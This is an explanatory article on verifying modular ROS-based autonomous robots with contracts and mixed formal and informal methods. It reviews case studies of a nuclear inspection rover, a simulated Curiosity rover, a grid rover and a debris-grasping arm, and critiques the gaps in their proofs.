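# Compositional and heterogeneous verification of modular autonomous robots

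## Modular robots and the tools used to verify their parts

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person steering it. Developers usually split its software into components that run side by side and exchange messages. For example, one component estimates the robot's position, another plans a path and another picks the next task. "Modular" here describes the software, not robots assembled from physical blocks, which are also called modular robots.

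Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, a precise description of what it should do. No single method suits every component of a modular robot, so researchers use heterogeneous verification, in which they check different components with different methods, formal (mathematical) or not. Each check covers only one component, so a further step, compositional verification, derives a property of the whole system from properties established separately for its parts.

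Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, apply both to a Jackal, a small wheeled rover, in a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover has to visit 12 waypoints, take a radiation reading at each, and drive back to the entrance if a reading is too high. The system model, a simplified graph of the robot's programs, has four components. Localisation estimates the rover's position from raw sensor data. Navigation receives that estimate and a movement command, drives the rover, and reports whether it has arrived. The Radiation Sensor component receives a measurement and a command to inspect, then outputs a status of green, orange or red and a message that the rover has inspected the waypoint. The Agent uses the outputs of Navigation and Radiation Sensor to issue one of two commands, move or inspect. The running software contains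 more programs, but Luckcuck and colleagues merged related ones and left out the internals of well-tested libraries.

### Nodes, topics, services and actions

The rover runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name is middleware, a layer of libraries that lets separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. According to *Nodes*, a page of the official ROS 2 documentation, each node should do one logical thing, and nodes can run on different machines or share a process.

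Nodes exchange streams of data, such as sensor readings, over topics, which are named, buffered channels. Any number of nodes can publish to the same topic, and any number can subscribe to it. Subscribers normally receive messages without any indication of which node sent them, so developers can replace one node without changing the others. A recording tool or a monitor can also subscribe to a live topic without interrupting the traffic.

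ROS enforces the type of each message field, but according to ROS 2's *Topics*, no automatic mechanism protects the field's meaning. For instance, the standard message for an inertial sensor carries angular velocity in radians per second. A node that published degrees per second would pass the type check, and every subscriber would compute with the wrong number.

A service is a call from one node to another with one request and one reply. The caller generally waits for the reply, so ROS 2's *Services* recommends services only for short computations. It also warns that if two nodes offer a service under the same name, which one gets the request is undefined. Longer jobs call for an action, which has a goal, a stream of feedback and a final result. The caller can cancel an action midway. ROS 2's *Actions* gives the example of a trip to a waypoint that takes seconds or minutes. Cancelling matters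 for a robot that makes its own decisions, since conditions may change during the trip. For this reason, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, changed the controls of a simulated Mars rover from services to actions.

### "Always", "eventually" and contracts

A robot's specification has to deal with time, and temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The formula □p ("always p") holds if p is true now and at every later moment. For the inspection rover, □(status is green, orange or red) means that the status never takes any other value. The formula ◇p ("eventually p") holds if p is true now or at some later moment, as in ◇(the rover has inspected all waypoints, or has abandoned the mission).

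The two combine. Cardoso and colleagues checked formulas of the shape

□(move_to_waypoint(A) → ◇ believes(at(A)))

on their Mars rover: whenever the decision program orders a move to waypoint A, it will at some point come to believe that the rover is at A. The formula is weaker than it looks. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an arrival after a year would satisfy it. And it ends in a belief, which is an entry in the program's store of facts, so a rover with a faulty position estimate could satisfy it while standing somewhere else.

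A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its behaviour when the assumption holds. Luckcuck and colleagues write it as A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o), which means that if input i satisfies the assumption A, the node eventually produces an output o that satisfies the guarantee G. The Radiation Sensor's contract assumes that the reading r is at least 0. It guarantees that, on a command to inspect waypoint i, the node marks i as inspected and sets the status to green for r below 120, orange from 120 up to 250, and red from 250 upwards. A reading of −5 violates the assumption, so the contract guarantees nothing. The contract also specifies no unit for r, which is just a real number, so it has the same gap as ROS's type checks.

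Contracts divide the verification work by module. Whoever checks the Agent can assume that the status is one of three colours, because whoever checks the Radiation Sensor must prove it. Inference rules then combine the contracts into a statement about the rover.

### Tools that search through states

Showing that a node keeps its contract is a separate job, and the node's construction largely decides the tool.

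Model checking uses a computer to explore every state of a model or program and test whether a property holds. It suits the Agent well because the Agent is a BDI agent, a program that makes decisions using beliefs, desires and intentions (roughly its facts, its aims and the plans it has committed to). The model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) takes the agent program itself and a temporal formula about its beliefs, goals or actions. It either confirms that the formula holds in every possible run or returns a run that breaks it. AJPF does not allow variables in its formulas, so Cardoso and colleagues had to write a separate formula for each waypoint. A bigger limitation is that such a check assumes the sensors are correct, as Luckcuck (2021) points out in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*.

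AJPF cannot check the messages between nodes. A process algebra such as Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) is better suited to these. It describes a program only by the events it takes part in, so a → b → SKIP is the process that does a, then b, then stops. An engineer gives the checker FDR4 a CSP description of the communicating nodes and a required pattern of events, for example that a result follows every goal a client sends. FDR4 explores the possible orders of events and reports any that breaks the pattern. It checks only the description, which Cardoso and colleagues built from the rover's ROS code, so it could have missed a misreading of that code.

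Plain CSP describes the order of events but not their timing. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. A tool such as UPPAAL checks a set of these automata against a property that may include deadlines, such as a stop command taking effect within half a second of a red reading. The check covers every combination of delays that the automata allow. An engineer measures or estimates these delays, and if the real robot exceeds one of them, the result is unreliable.

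Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM take a model with random transitions and compute the probability that a property holds, for instance that a rover completes its round when its sensor fails on one reading in a thousand. The result may have many decimal places, but it is only as reliable as the failure rate put into the model.

### Tools that prove

Deductive verification uses logical inference instead of search, often with an automated prover. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer annotates each routine with conditions that must hold before and after it, and each loop with an invariant, a condition that every pass must preserve. Dafny turns these into logical statements, which the Z3 prover tries to prove. A successful proof covers every input that meets the preconditions, even if there are infinitely many. A failed proof is harder to interpret,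 because the program may be wrong or the prover may only lack a helpful invariant. ROS nodes are usually written in C++ or Python, and Cardoso and colleagues judged in 2020 that verifying this code directly was not feasible. They therefore verified a Dafny model of how the rover's agent handles its inputs, and whether the running software matches that model remains unproven.

A braking rover is a hybrid system because it moves continuously while its controller switches between discrete choices. Provers such as KeYmaera take the controller's rules and differential equations for the movement, both written in differential dynamic logic, and can prove, for example, that the rover never touches an obstacle. The proof applies to a vehicle that obeys the equations, so it covers wet floors, worn brakes and late position estimates only if the model includes them.

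### Tools that run the robot

Simulation tests run the software itself, so they need no model of it. The tester supplies scenarios and a simulated world, commonly in the 3D simulator Gazebo, and sees whether the robot behaves correctly in those runs. The tests don't show what would happen in other scenarios, or how the robot would handle anything the simulator leaves out. For example, the simulated waste store has no sensor noise, so even a thousand runs there would not show how well Localisation handles it. Crude simulators can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field tests. Reproducing a known bug is easier than finding it, so the same simulation would have caught at most that many of them beforehand.

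A runtime monitor checks a running robot against a specification and reports or blocks violations. ROSMonitoring, a tool for ROS, inserts monitors between nodes so that the messages of interest have to pass through them. Because a monitor works with data from the real environment, it is well suited to checking assumptions made during design. Cardoso and colleagues used one to test whether wind and radiation readings matched what their Dafny model assumed. A monitor covers only the current run, and it uses memory, processor time and sometimes bandwidth. It also cannot show that a robot has violated a requirement that an event "eventually" happens, since the event may still happen later, so such a requirement needs a deadline before a monitor can enforce it.

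The inspection rover's components could be matched to tools as follows. Other pairings would also be defensible, as Cardoso and colleagues say of their own choices.

| Tool | Part of the rover | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent model checking (AJPF) | Agent | After a red reading, does the Agent always choose the entrance? |
| Process algebra (CSP, FDR4) | Messages between nodes | Does a result follow every inspect command? |
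| Timed automata (UPPAAL) | Messages with deadlines | How late can a stop command reach Navigation? |
| Probabilistic model checking (PRISM) | Agent and its surroundings | How likely is a complete round of 12 waypoints? |
| Deductive verification (Dafny) | Path planning | Do planned paths avoid mapped obstacles on a map of any size? |
| Hybrid-systems proof (KeYmaera) | Motion control | Can the rover always stop short of a wall? |
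| Simulation tests (Gazebo) | Navigation | How far from its goal does the rover stop? |
| Runtime monitor (ROSMonitoring) | Any node that publishes on a topic | Has an impossible status just appeared? |

### Why one tool is not enough

Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as a model grows. Suppose a model of the store records, for each waypoint, whether the rover has inspected it and which of the three colours applies. That makes six combinations per waypoint and 6¹², about 2.2 billion, for all 12, before the model includes the rover's position. Each additional waypoint multiplies the total by six. Good tools avoid visiting many of these states one by one, and Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, mention two techniques for doing so with robot swarms, though both depend on the robots behaving alike. Even small problems can be too large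 to check. Some of the Liverpool researchers behind the waste-store study had earlier tried to model-check the route planner of another inspection rover, and could not verify its requirements on grids larger than 4 × 4.

They switched to a proof in Event-B, a notation for developing systems by stepwise refinement. The proof covered grids of any size, but for a more abstract planner than the one they had started with. Proofs usually involve this kind of simplification because they need a mathematical model of the system and often of its surroundings. Farrell and colleagues note that attempts to close the reality gap, the difference between such a model and the world, often make the model too large to analyse. They also claim that model checking can work directly on implemented code "whereas theorem proving cannot", which is too strong, since Dafny proves properties of programs written in its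 own language. Still, theorem proving is hard to apply directly to a typical ROS node in C++ or Python.

Learned components can lack a specification to verify them against. For example, a neural network that recognises leaking barrels in camera images has no written, pixel-level definition of a leaking barrel. Engineers can check narrower properties, such as whether two images that look identical to a person ever receive different labels, and they can test the network on new images, but neither method proves that it recognises barrels. Luckcuck recommends keeping such a component away from direct control of the motors and pairing it with a governor, a simpler checker that stops output outside a safe range from reaching the rest of the system.

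The case for combining methods developed from a literature survey at the University of Liverpool. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018; journal version 2019), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues catalogued which formal tools researchers had used on which robots, from pilotless aircraft to foraging swarms. Farrell and colleagues, drawing on the unfinished survey, observed that most such work centred on one tool suited to one type of property. They found exceptions, such as a group that had checked a driverless car joining and leaving a platoon, using AJPF for its decisions, UPPAAL for timing and a separate method for spatial reasoning. But these combinations were built for individual cases, and no general framework existed. At York, Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018) drew up a research agenda on the same theme, including the threats to adoption, in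 *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*.

Farrell and colleagues proposed starting with ROS because its nodes already divide a robot's software into components. They suggested writing assume-guarantee clauses for each node, in whatever logic suits it, and verifying the nodes one at a time. They acknowledged that earlier attempts to integrate formal methods had mostly produced theoretical frameworks, small case studies and prototype tools. Two years later, Cardoso and colleagues tried a combination of four methods on a simulation of the Curiosity rover.

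## Two planetary rovers verified part by part with different tools

A team on Earth makes most of the real Curiosity rover's decisions, and a message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. A rover that made more of its own decisions could work faster, but someone would first have to show that those decisions were safe. Cardoso and colleagues tried this in simulation. They took a teaching website's ROS simulation of Curiosity, which uses NASA's public 3D models of the rover and the Martian terrain, and added an agent to make the high-level decisions.

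The agent's map has four waypoints. The rover starts at o and then patrols A, B and C in a loop. It should skip any waypoint with high radiation until the level drops. It needs its arm and mast open to collect data, but opening them in high wind is unsafe. Cardoso and colleagues did not model the battery and assumed that it always held enough charge.

The agent is written in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. It can drive in a given direction, go to a waypoint, and open or close the arm or the mast. A bridge program carries each command into ROS, where a client node passes it as a goal to a server node that controls the wheels, arm or mast. Messages on ROS topics travel back over the bridge and become the agent's beliefs.

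### Four checks on the simulated Curiosity

Cardoso and colleagues ran AJPF on the agent program itself, so this check needed no separate model of the agent. One of the properties, shown earlier, was that after an order to move to a waypoint, the agent eventually believes it is there. That belief starts as a message from ROS, and the ROS nodes are not part of the agent program.

The Dafny check covers a hand-written model of how the agent responds to its surroundings. One of its conditions is

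ensures (wheelsready && armready && mastready) == false ==> actions == []

The list of chosen actions must be empty until the wheels, arm and mast have all finished starting up. Dafny also proved that the rover in the model is never at B while the environment there is marked "Radiation". The radiation at B falls over time according to a routine the researchers wrote themselves.

Another condition requires the method that classifies the environment to return "Fine" if wind speed and radiation are both below 5. This is weak on its own because it leaves the result open when either reading is 5 or more. A method that always returned "Fine", even in a storm, would satisfy it. If the agent relied on that method, the condition about B would also hold, because the environment would never be marked "Radiation".

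The CSP check also covers a model, this time of the messages between client and server nodes. Cardoso and colleagues illustrate one of its properties, that a client that sends a goal eventually receives a result, with the process

send_goal_arm?_ → executeGoal.arm → SKIP

in which the client sends any goal, the arm server begins to execute it, and the process ends. There is no result event in it, so as printed it better fits another property on their list, that a goal starts executing on the correct server.

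The monitors check live messages. One checks that wind speed and radiation are always positive and that, as in the Dafny model, the environment is "Fine" when both are below 5. Cardoso and colleagues describe this as bridging the gap between the Dafny model and the real environment. In this study, though, the messages came from a simulation, so the monitor compared the model with a simulator rather than the real environment.

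### What the four results don't add up to

If the rover's position estimate drifts, its software can place it at C while it is at B in high radiation. All four verification results can still hold. The agent believes that it has reached C, as the AJPF property requires. The Dafny model also places the rover at C. The wheel server has returned a result, as the CSP property requires. The radiation reading is high but positive, so the monitor reports no violation.

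The agent also exists in two versions, the Gwendolen program and the Dafny model, and no proof shows that they choose the same actions. So the Dafny result about B does not carry over to the program that drives the rover, even with a perfect position estimate.

Cardoso and colleagues leave linking the results to future work, though they claim in the abstract that the combined evidence provides "overall assurance". They don't report any errors found by the checks. The study shows that one team can apply four methods to one robot, but it gives little idea of how many faults the combination would catch. Other researchers have since used the same tools together, for example AJPF and Dafny on a ground robot in *Safe-ROS* (2025).

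Later in 2020, some of the same researchers suggested a way to link parts verified with different tools. In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, they wrote each component's contract in first-order logic and then checked the component with whatever tool suited it. Their example was a simplified rover on a grid map, with a planner in Event-B and an agent in Gwendolen. The proposal had no tool support at the time.

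### A grid rover with formal requirements

Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, connected their results using existing tools, three of them from NASA's Ames Research Center. Their rover explores a square grid of known size, visits every hot spot, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. It isn't from an actual mission, and the team assumed it would work indoors, where the environment is less uncertain.

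A vision component reports obstacles and an infrared component reports hot cells. A goal-reasoning agent picks the hottest unvisited cell, or the charger if the battery cannot cover the trip to that cell and then to the charger. A planner generates routes, and a plan-reasoning agent chooses the shortest.

The team started from a hazard analysis, which produced 25 hazards. The two most general were losing the rover and finishing the inspection before visiting every hot spot. From these they derived three system requirements:

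- R1: the battery never runs empty.
- R2: the rover never hits an obstacle.
- R3: the rover visits every hot spot that it can reach.

They broke these down into requirements for individual components, which brought the total to 28. The analysis also led to design changes, such as adding a component that checks that the starting position, charger, obstacles and hot spots don't overlap on the map.

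They then wrote all 28 requirements in NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). FRET accepts a restricted form of English, with fixed slots for the component, condition, timing and response, and translates it into temporal logic. R1 became "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0".

Writing requirements in this form forces decisions that ordinary English leaves open. One requirement was to choose the charging station as the next destination whenever the recharge flag "is set to true". The FRET version applies only when the flag changes from false to true, or at the first step if it starts out true, so it does not constrain the destination while the flag stays true. Seven requirements needed the phrase "for all", which FRET doesn't support, so the team used placeholders and filled them in at a later stage.

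### Contracts on the Simulink model

The team drew the rover's architecture in Simulink, a block-diagram tool for designing and simulating systems. NASA's CoCoSim tool translates the diagram into Lustre, a language for programs that run in repeated steps, and attaches contracts generated from the FRET requirements. The model checker Kind 2 then checks whether the contract of the whole system follows from the contracts of its components.

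This worked quickly for R1. Kind 2 needed only the contracts of the battery monitor and the hardware interface, and it finished in under 20 seconds. The designers had helped by making the remaining charge a visible output, which the derivation needed. R2 could not be derived at all, because it depends on the vision component, for which there was no CoCoSim model. R3 worked only on small grids. Bourbouh and colleagues give these times on a poster about the work:

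| Grid | R1 (battery) | R3 (all hot spots) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.487 seconds | 0.487 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 2.395 seconds | 9.08 hours |
| 5 × 5 | 4.298 seconds | no answer after two days |

The poster's figure for R3 on the 3 × 3 grid is the same as the one for R1. This may be a copying mistake, because the paper gives "minutes" for R3.

R3 is harder because it involves a loop. The agent picks a goal, the interface drives the rover there, the list of visited cells changes, and the agent picks again. Kind 2 has to check this loop over many rounds, with contracts that contain arrays with an entry for every cell and conditions that range over all cells. If each cell is either visited or not, a 4 × 4 grid allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different lists of visited cells, and a 5 × 5 grid allows 2²⁵, about 33.6 million. Kind 2 reasons about many states at once, so its running time need not grow by the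 same factor, but it was still too slow.

Luckcuck and colleagues later attributed the 4 × 4 limit to the planner's requirements, but the 2021 paper is less clear. It reports the limit for R3 and for the rule that the goal-reasoning agent must choose the hottest unvisited cell. Neither is among the six requirements that the team encoded in Event-B, which mostly concern routes. So the Event-B proof did not extend R3 to larger grids, and nobody proved that the rover would visit every hot spot on a 5 × 5 grid.

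### A proof for any grid size

An Event-B model has variables, events that change them, and invariants that must always hold. For each event, the Rodin tool generates statements to prove, typically that if an invariant holds before the event, it also holds afterwards. The team described the grid and its obstacles as sets without listing their members, so the proofs apply to a grid of any size.

One of the invariants requires planned routes to avoid obstacles:

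∀p, x · p ∈ PlanSet ∧ x ∈ p ⇒ x ∉ Obs

Here PlanSet contains the generated plans, each plan p is a set of cells, and Obs is the set of obstacles. The formula means that no cell on any plan contains an obstacle. The prover completed most of the required proofs automatically, and the others were fairly straightforward to do by hand.

Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may have lost some accuracy, because the proof does not cover the Simulink model. The Event-B planner is a simple search algorithm, and its plans have no built-in order because Event-B works with sets. The team had to add a function for adjacent cells to ensure that each set could be arranged into a route.

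The requirement to select the shortest path also became weaker. The invariant only compares the chosen plan with the other plans in PlanSet, and the model limits how many plans the planner generates. If the shortest route on the grid isn't among them, the planner can satisfy the invariant with a longer one.

*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025), a review of this study and three others, notes that FRET has no automatic translation into Event-B. The rover team wrote the Event-B version by hand, using the FRET version as a guide. They also relied on manual reviews to check that the Simulink, Kind 2 and Event-B models described the same design.

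Bourbouh and colleagues brought the results together in an assurance case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. For R1, the argument includes separate claims that the formal requirement matches the English one, that CoCoSim's results are trustworthy, and that the different models agree. The Curiosity study had nothing comparable. People still have to judge these claims, and the team describes much of the integration of results as ad hoc. Like the Curiosity results, the argument depends on the rover locating itself correctly, which the team could not formally verify.

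### Verifying a debris-grasping arm after it was built

Unlike the two rover studies, *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) had to match a proof to finished software on physical hardware. The system, almost complete when verification began, is a robotic arm that grasps a spent rocket motor in orbit and pulls it closer. Its Python software uses a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera to calculate where to grip the motor's nozzle.

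Farrell and colleagues translated the existing algorithm from code into a Dafny model, rather than developing a verified model first and then turning it into code. Dafny proved, among other things, that the chosen grasp is the best of the candidates by the algorithm's criteria. The researchers chose Dafny partly because it resembles Python, which made the translation easier, but similar syntax does not prove that the two programs behave alike.

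The Python code calls library functions that Dafny doesn't have, so the researchers wrote simplified versions. One function removes points beyond a certain depth from a point cloud. If that would remove every point, the Dafny version returns a copy of the original cloud, because a requirement forbids an empty one. The proof applies to the Python code only if the library function does the same. Dafny also treats real numbers as exact, whereas Python rounds them.

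To check the running software, they ran monitors for eight requirements on log files from a simulator and from a physical testbed with two robot arms. All the requirements held in simulation, but two failed at first on the testbed. The arm was supposed to pull the target 0.3 to 0.5, but its safety mode enforced a shorter pull. (The list of requirements gives this range in metres, while the discussion gives it in centimetres.) The gripper was also supposed to apply its maximum force of 180 newtons, but it could not always reach it. The Dafny model includes neither the pull nor the force, so no proof about it could have revealed these problems.

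Farrell and colleagues responded by relaxing the requirements to a distance of 0.2 to 0.5 and a force of 100 to 180 newtons. Requiring exactly the gripper's maximum force was probably a mistake. But they chose the new force range through experiments with the same kind of equipment, so if a monitor detects no violation, that mostly confirms that the gripper is behaving as it did in those experiments.

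They also tested the monitors by reducing the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations. This shows that the monitors work, but not how many unexpected faults they would catch, because the test used a single fault chosen by people who knew what the monitors checked.

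## Contracts between ROS nodes and the rules that combine them

The 2020 proposal to link components through contracts, *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, came with a small calculus, a set of inference rules for combining them. The full method followed in 2022, and Luckcuck and colleagues published a revised version in the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in August 2026. It has five steps:

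1. Reduce the graph of running ROS nodes to a system model.
2. Write a contract for each node in the system model.
3. Combine the contracts by inference rules to derive a property of the whole robot.
4. Check that each node keeps its contract, using whatever method suits the node.
5. Generate runtime monitors from the contracts.

The third step establishes what the contracts together imply, and the fourth checks whether the nodes satisfy them. If both succeed, the robot has the derived property. Engineers can also go back a step. For instance, if a guarantee is too strict to verify, they can rewrite it or check the difficult part with a monitor.

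### Reducing the ROS graph

The ROS tool rqt_graph draws all running nodes and the links between them. For a small robot, this drawing can serve as the system model. For a larger one, Luckcuck and colleagues remove nodes that other users have already shown to be reliable and nodes too simple to affect the ones under study. They then merge related nodes into compound nodes and add any programs that run outside ROS.

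On the nuclear rover, Navigation combines the wheel velocity controller and move_base, a widely used path-planning package. Localisation combines the nodes for the inertial sensor and odometry (estimating distance travelled from the robot's own motion). The Agent had to be added by hand because it is a Gwendolen program, which ROS doesn't include in its graph.

Engineers make these choices by judgement. The general instructions give move_base as an example of a node that they could remove, yet in the case study it is the core of Navigation. The finished model only has to resemble the implementation, and the method has no check for this. If an engineer removed a manual-driving node from the model and that node also published movement commands, the rover could receive commands that no contract covers. It could then behave differently from the model even if every modelled node kept its contract.

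### The ROS Contract Language

The contracts use first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not" and "implies", along with statements about all objects or at least one. Luckcuck and colleagues write them in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), a plain-text notation that they designed for the purpose. An RCL file has a context clause, which declares types and constants that the nodes share, and a clause for each node with its inputs, outputs, topics, assumptions and guarantees. A node may have no assumptions, but it needs at least one guarantee. The Agent's only assumption is

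assume( in.radiationStatus in {red, orange, green} )

Another line connects this variable to a field of a ROS message. The field can hold any text string, but the contract's type allows only three colours. The verification assumes that the program never sends any other string. As a precaution, the monitors treat an unknown string like red or orange.

The ROS command contains a waypoint number, but the contract's move command takes coordinates, so a special rule finds the coordinates by inverting the map from coordinates to waypoint numbers. This only works if each number belongs to a single point, which the map's declared type does not require.

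The topic lines are for the monitors, and nothing automatically links a contract to the ROS program. RCL can refer to topics but not to services or actions, so it cannot describe an action's goal and result. By contrast, the contracts package from a working group on safety-critical ROS 2 puts conditions directly into the source code of C++ functions. This keeps the conditions close to the program but limits them to C++ and to individual functions.

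Luckcuck and colleagues also wrote a tool called Vanda, which checks the grammar of an RCL file and translates the contracts into mathematical notation or into monitors. It does not check whether the contracts fit together.

### What a contract means for a stream of messages

The short form of a contract, A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o), leaves out the fact that a node handles one message after another. To include this, Luckcuck and colleagues treat each stream as a list. They write [i | S] for a list whose first item is i and whose remaining items are S. The contract then becomes

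InStream([i | S]) ∧ A(i) ∧ OutStream(T) ⇒ ◇( InStream(S) ∧ G(o) ∧ OutStream([o | T]) )

The left side describes a node that has already produced outputs T and whose next input i satisfies the assumption. The right side describes a later moment, when the node has consumed i and added an output o that satisfies the guarantee.

Suppose the Radiation Sensor has been told to inspect and has two readings to process, 130 and then 90, and its only earlier output is green. Under the contract, it will eventually reach a state where only 90 is left and the outputs are orange and green, newest first. Luckcuck and colleagues chose "eventually", with no deadline, because processing takes time and they had no precise figures for how long. They suggest that engineers could replace it with real deadlines later.

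Each contract in the inference rules begins with "for all i and o", which, read literally, would require every conceivable output to satisfy the guarantee. The list version also makes clear that o is the output the node actually produces.

### Rules for chains, branches, joins and loops

Each rule starts from nodes that keep their contracts. It then requires a match between their inputs and outputs, and a proof that the guarantees of the sending nodes imply the assumptions of the receiving ones. (The grid rover's requirements in the earlier study were also called R1 to R3, but they have nothing to do with these rules.)

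| Rule | Connection | Implication to prove | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, chain | each oₖ = iₖ₊₁ | each Gₖ(oₖ) ⇒ Aₖ₊₁(iₖ₊₁) | A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇Gₙ(oₙ) |
| R2, branch | o₁ = i₂ ∪ … ∪ iₙ | G₁(o₁) ⇒ A₂(i₂) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(iₙ) | A₁(i₁) ⇒ ◇G₂(o₂) ∧ … ∧ ◇Gₙ(oₙ) |
| R3, join | iₙ = o₁ ∪ … ∪ oₙ₋₁ | G₁(o₁) ∧ … ∧ Gₙ₋₁(oₙ₋₁) ⇒ Aₙ(iₙ) | A₁(i₁) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ₋₁(iₙ₋₁) ⇒ ◇Gₙ(oₙ) |

Here ∪ merges lists of variables. In a chain, if the first node's input is valid, the last node eventually produces an output that meets its guarantee. In a branch, one node feeds several others, and each of them eventually meets its guarantee. In a join, several nodes feed one, which meets its guarantee if the inputs to all of those nodes were valid.

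The 2020 workshop paper applied an early version of the chain rule twice. A detection component reports obstacles to a planner, which produces a set of plans that avoid them, and an agent picks the shortest plan. The paper concluded that if the detection component receives valid input, the agent eventually returns the shortest path. But a chain's conclusion includes only the last guarantee, and the agent's guarantee only concerns length. The planner's guarantee includes obstacle avoidance, but deriving it takes a separate use of the rule, and nothing links the two conclusions to the same plan.

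R4 covers loops. Luckcuck and colleagues call it an extension because it comes from applying the other three rules to the nodes in a loop, which gives one condition from each. Suppose that node 0, outside the loop, feeds node 1, node 1 feeds node 2, and node 2 sends its output both back to node 1 and on to node 3. The conditions would then be

G₀(o₀) ∧ G₂(o₂) ⇒ A₁(i₁) (join)

G₁(o₁) ⇒ A₂(i₂) (chain)

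G₂(o₂) ⇒ A₃(i₃) (branch)

and the hoped-for conclusion is that a valid input to node 0 eventually leads to a correct output from node 3. The difficulty is getting started. Node 1 needs an output from node 2, which needs an output from node 1. Luckcuck and colleagues assume that every node in the loop finishes its work and produces a correct result for each input. They acknowledge that reasoning about loops typically requires invariants, which can be hard to find, and leave these to future work.

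### The join rule on the nuclear rover

The case study uses R3 because the Agent receives input from both Navigation and Radiation Sensor. Navigation assumes that the position estimate is a single pair of coordinates. It guarantees that at(x, y) is true exactly when the current command is to move to (x, y) and the estimated position is (x, y). The Radiation Sensor's contract, with its thresholds of 120 and 250, appeared earlier. The Agent's assumption is that the status is red, orange or green, so the implication to prove is

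G_N(o_N) ∧ G_R(o_R) ⇒ radiationStatus ∈ {red, orange, green}

with N for Navigation and R for Radiation Sensor. Once this is proved, R3 gives the system-level property

(∃! x, y · position(x, y)) ∧ 0 ≤ r ⇒ ◇G_A(o_A)

where ∃! means "there is exactly one" and A stands for the Agent. In words, if there is a unique position estimate and the radiation reading isn't negative, the Agent's guarantee eventually holds. Luckcuck and colleagues describe the first condition as the robot being in a valid, unique position, but it only concerns the estimate.

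Luckcuck and colleagues observe that the implication is true by the definition of radiationStatus, whose type contains only the three colours. It does not depend on the two guarantees, and it could not be proved from them without the type. Navigation's guarantee does not mention the status, and the Radiation Sensor's guarantee applies only after an inspect command, so it allows any status while the rover is being told to move.

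The type also makes the Agent's assumption always true. So the Agent's contract alone implies ◇G_A, with no conditions on position or radiation, and this is stronger than the derived property. Luckcuck and colleagues take the derivation to show that the Agent's guarantee depends on the other two nodes working correctly. The Agent does need their messages, but the proof doesn't use anything those nodes guarantee about the contents.

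The connections also don't satisfy R3, which requires the Agent's inputs to be exactly the outputs of the other two nodes. One of the Agent's inputs is the map from coordinates to waypoint numbers, which neither node produces. This is easy to fix by declaring the map as a constant in the context clause.

A more serious problem is that in the rules, every guarantee has the form G(o), a statement about outputs, whereas all three guarantees in this derivation also mention inputs. For example, the Agent's guarantee depends on the status it received. The derived property does not include that status, so it does not connect the Agent's command to the reading r. It therefore does not imply that the rover returns to the entrance when r reaches 250, which is one of the mission's four requirements. To keep the connection, guarantees would need the form G(i, o), and the rules would need to carry the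 intermediate values through to the conclusion. Instead, Luckcuck and colleagues explain in prose how the Agent's guarantees support the requirements.

The rule also doesn't check whether the final guarantee makes sense. One part of the Agent's guarantee sends the rover to the exit if the status is red or orange, or if there is no waypoint i + 1. The formula applies this to every natural number i instead of just the current waypoint. Since there is no waypoint 14, taking i = 13 sends the rover to the exit at all times. That contradicts another part of the guarantee, which requires the Agent to inspect a waypoint on arrival if the rover hasn't yet inspected it. The English version makes the intention clear, and tying i to the current waypoint would fix the formula, but the derivation works with or without this fix.

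### What the user of the rules has to ensure

The rules hold only under certain conditions, some of which are easy to overlook:

- **Outputs persist.** Two things that each happen eventually need not happen together. A traffic light is eventually red and eventually green, but never both. R3 needs all of a node's inputs at the same time, so Luckcuck and colleagues assume that an output remains available once a node has produced it, and they leave it to the user to make sure of this.
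- **A node takes one item at a time.** It consumes one item from its input stream and produces at most one. This makes it hard to describe bursts of data, asynchronous communication or a node that averages ten readings. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest processing the stream beforehand or splitting the contract.
- **Contracts don't depend on each other in a circle.** The rover's data does flow in a circle, because the Agent commands Navigation and Navigation reports back to the Agent. The derivation avoids a circular argument because Navigation's assumption mentions the position but not the command.
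- **Every node keeps its contract.** The rules require this for all valid inputs. Luckcuck and colleagues checked Navigation by running simulations, which cover only some of them.

The persistence condition matters for the rover. Navigation guarantees that `at` is true only while the current command is a move, so `at` becomes false for every position once the Agent commands an inspection. But the Agent's guarantee to drive on after an inspection applies only where `at` is true. The contracts therefore imply that the rover drives on if the Agent still uses the arrival report from before the inspection, but they allow it to stay where it is forever if the Agent uses the newer report.

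People also have to apply the rules by hand, though Luckcuck and colleagues plan to automate this with a theorem prover such as Vampire. They omit the soundness proofs, which would show that true premises always give a true conclusion, and describe the rules as "simple and therefore transparently sound". This description is reasonable for R1, because if each contract holds at every moment, a valid first input eventually leads to G₁, which implies A₂, which eventually leads to G₂, and so on. R3 is sound only with the persistence assumption, but the formula omits it, and a proof would have required them to include it.

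### A general theory of contracts

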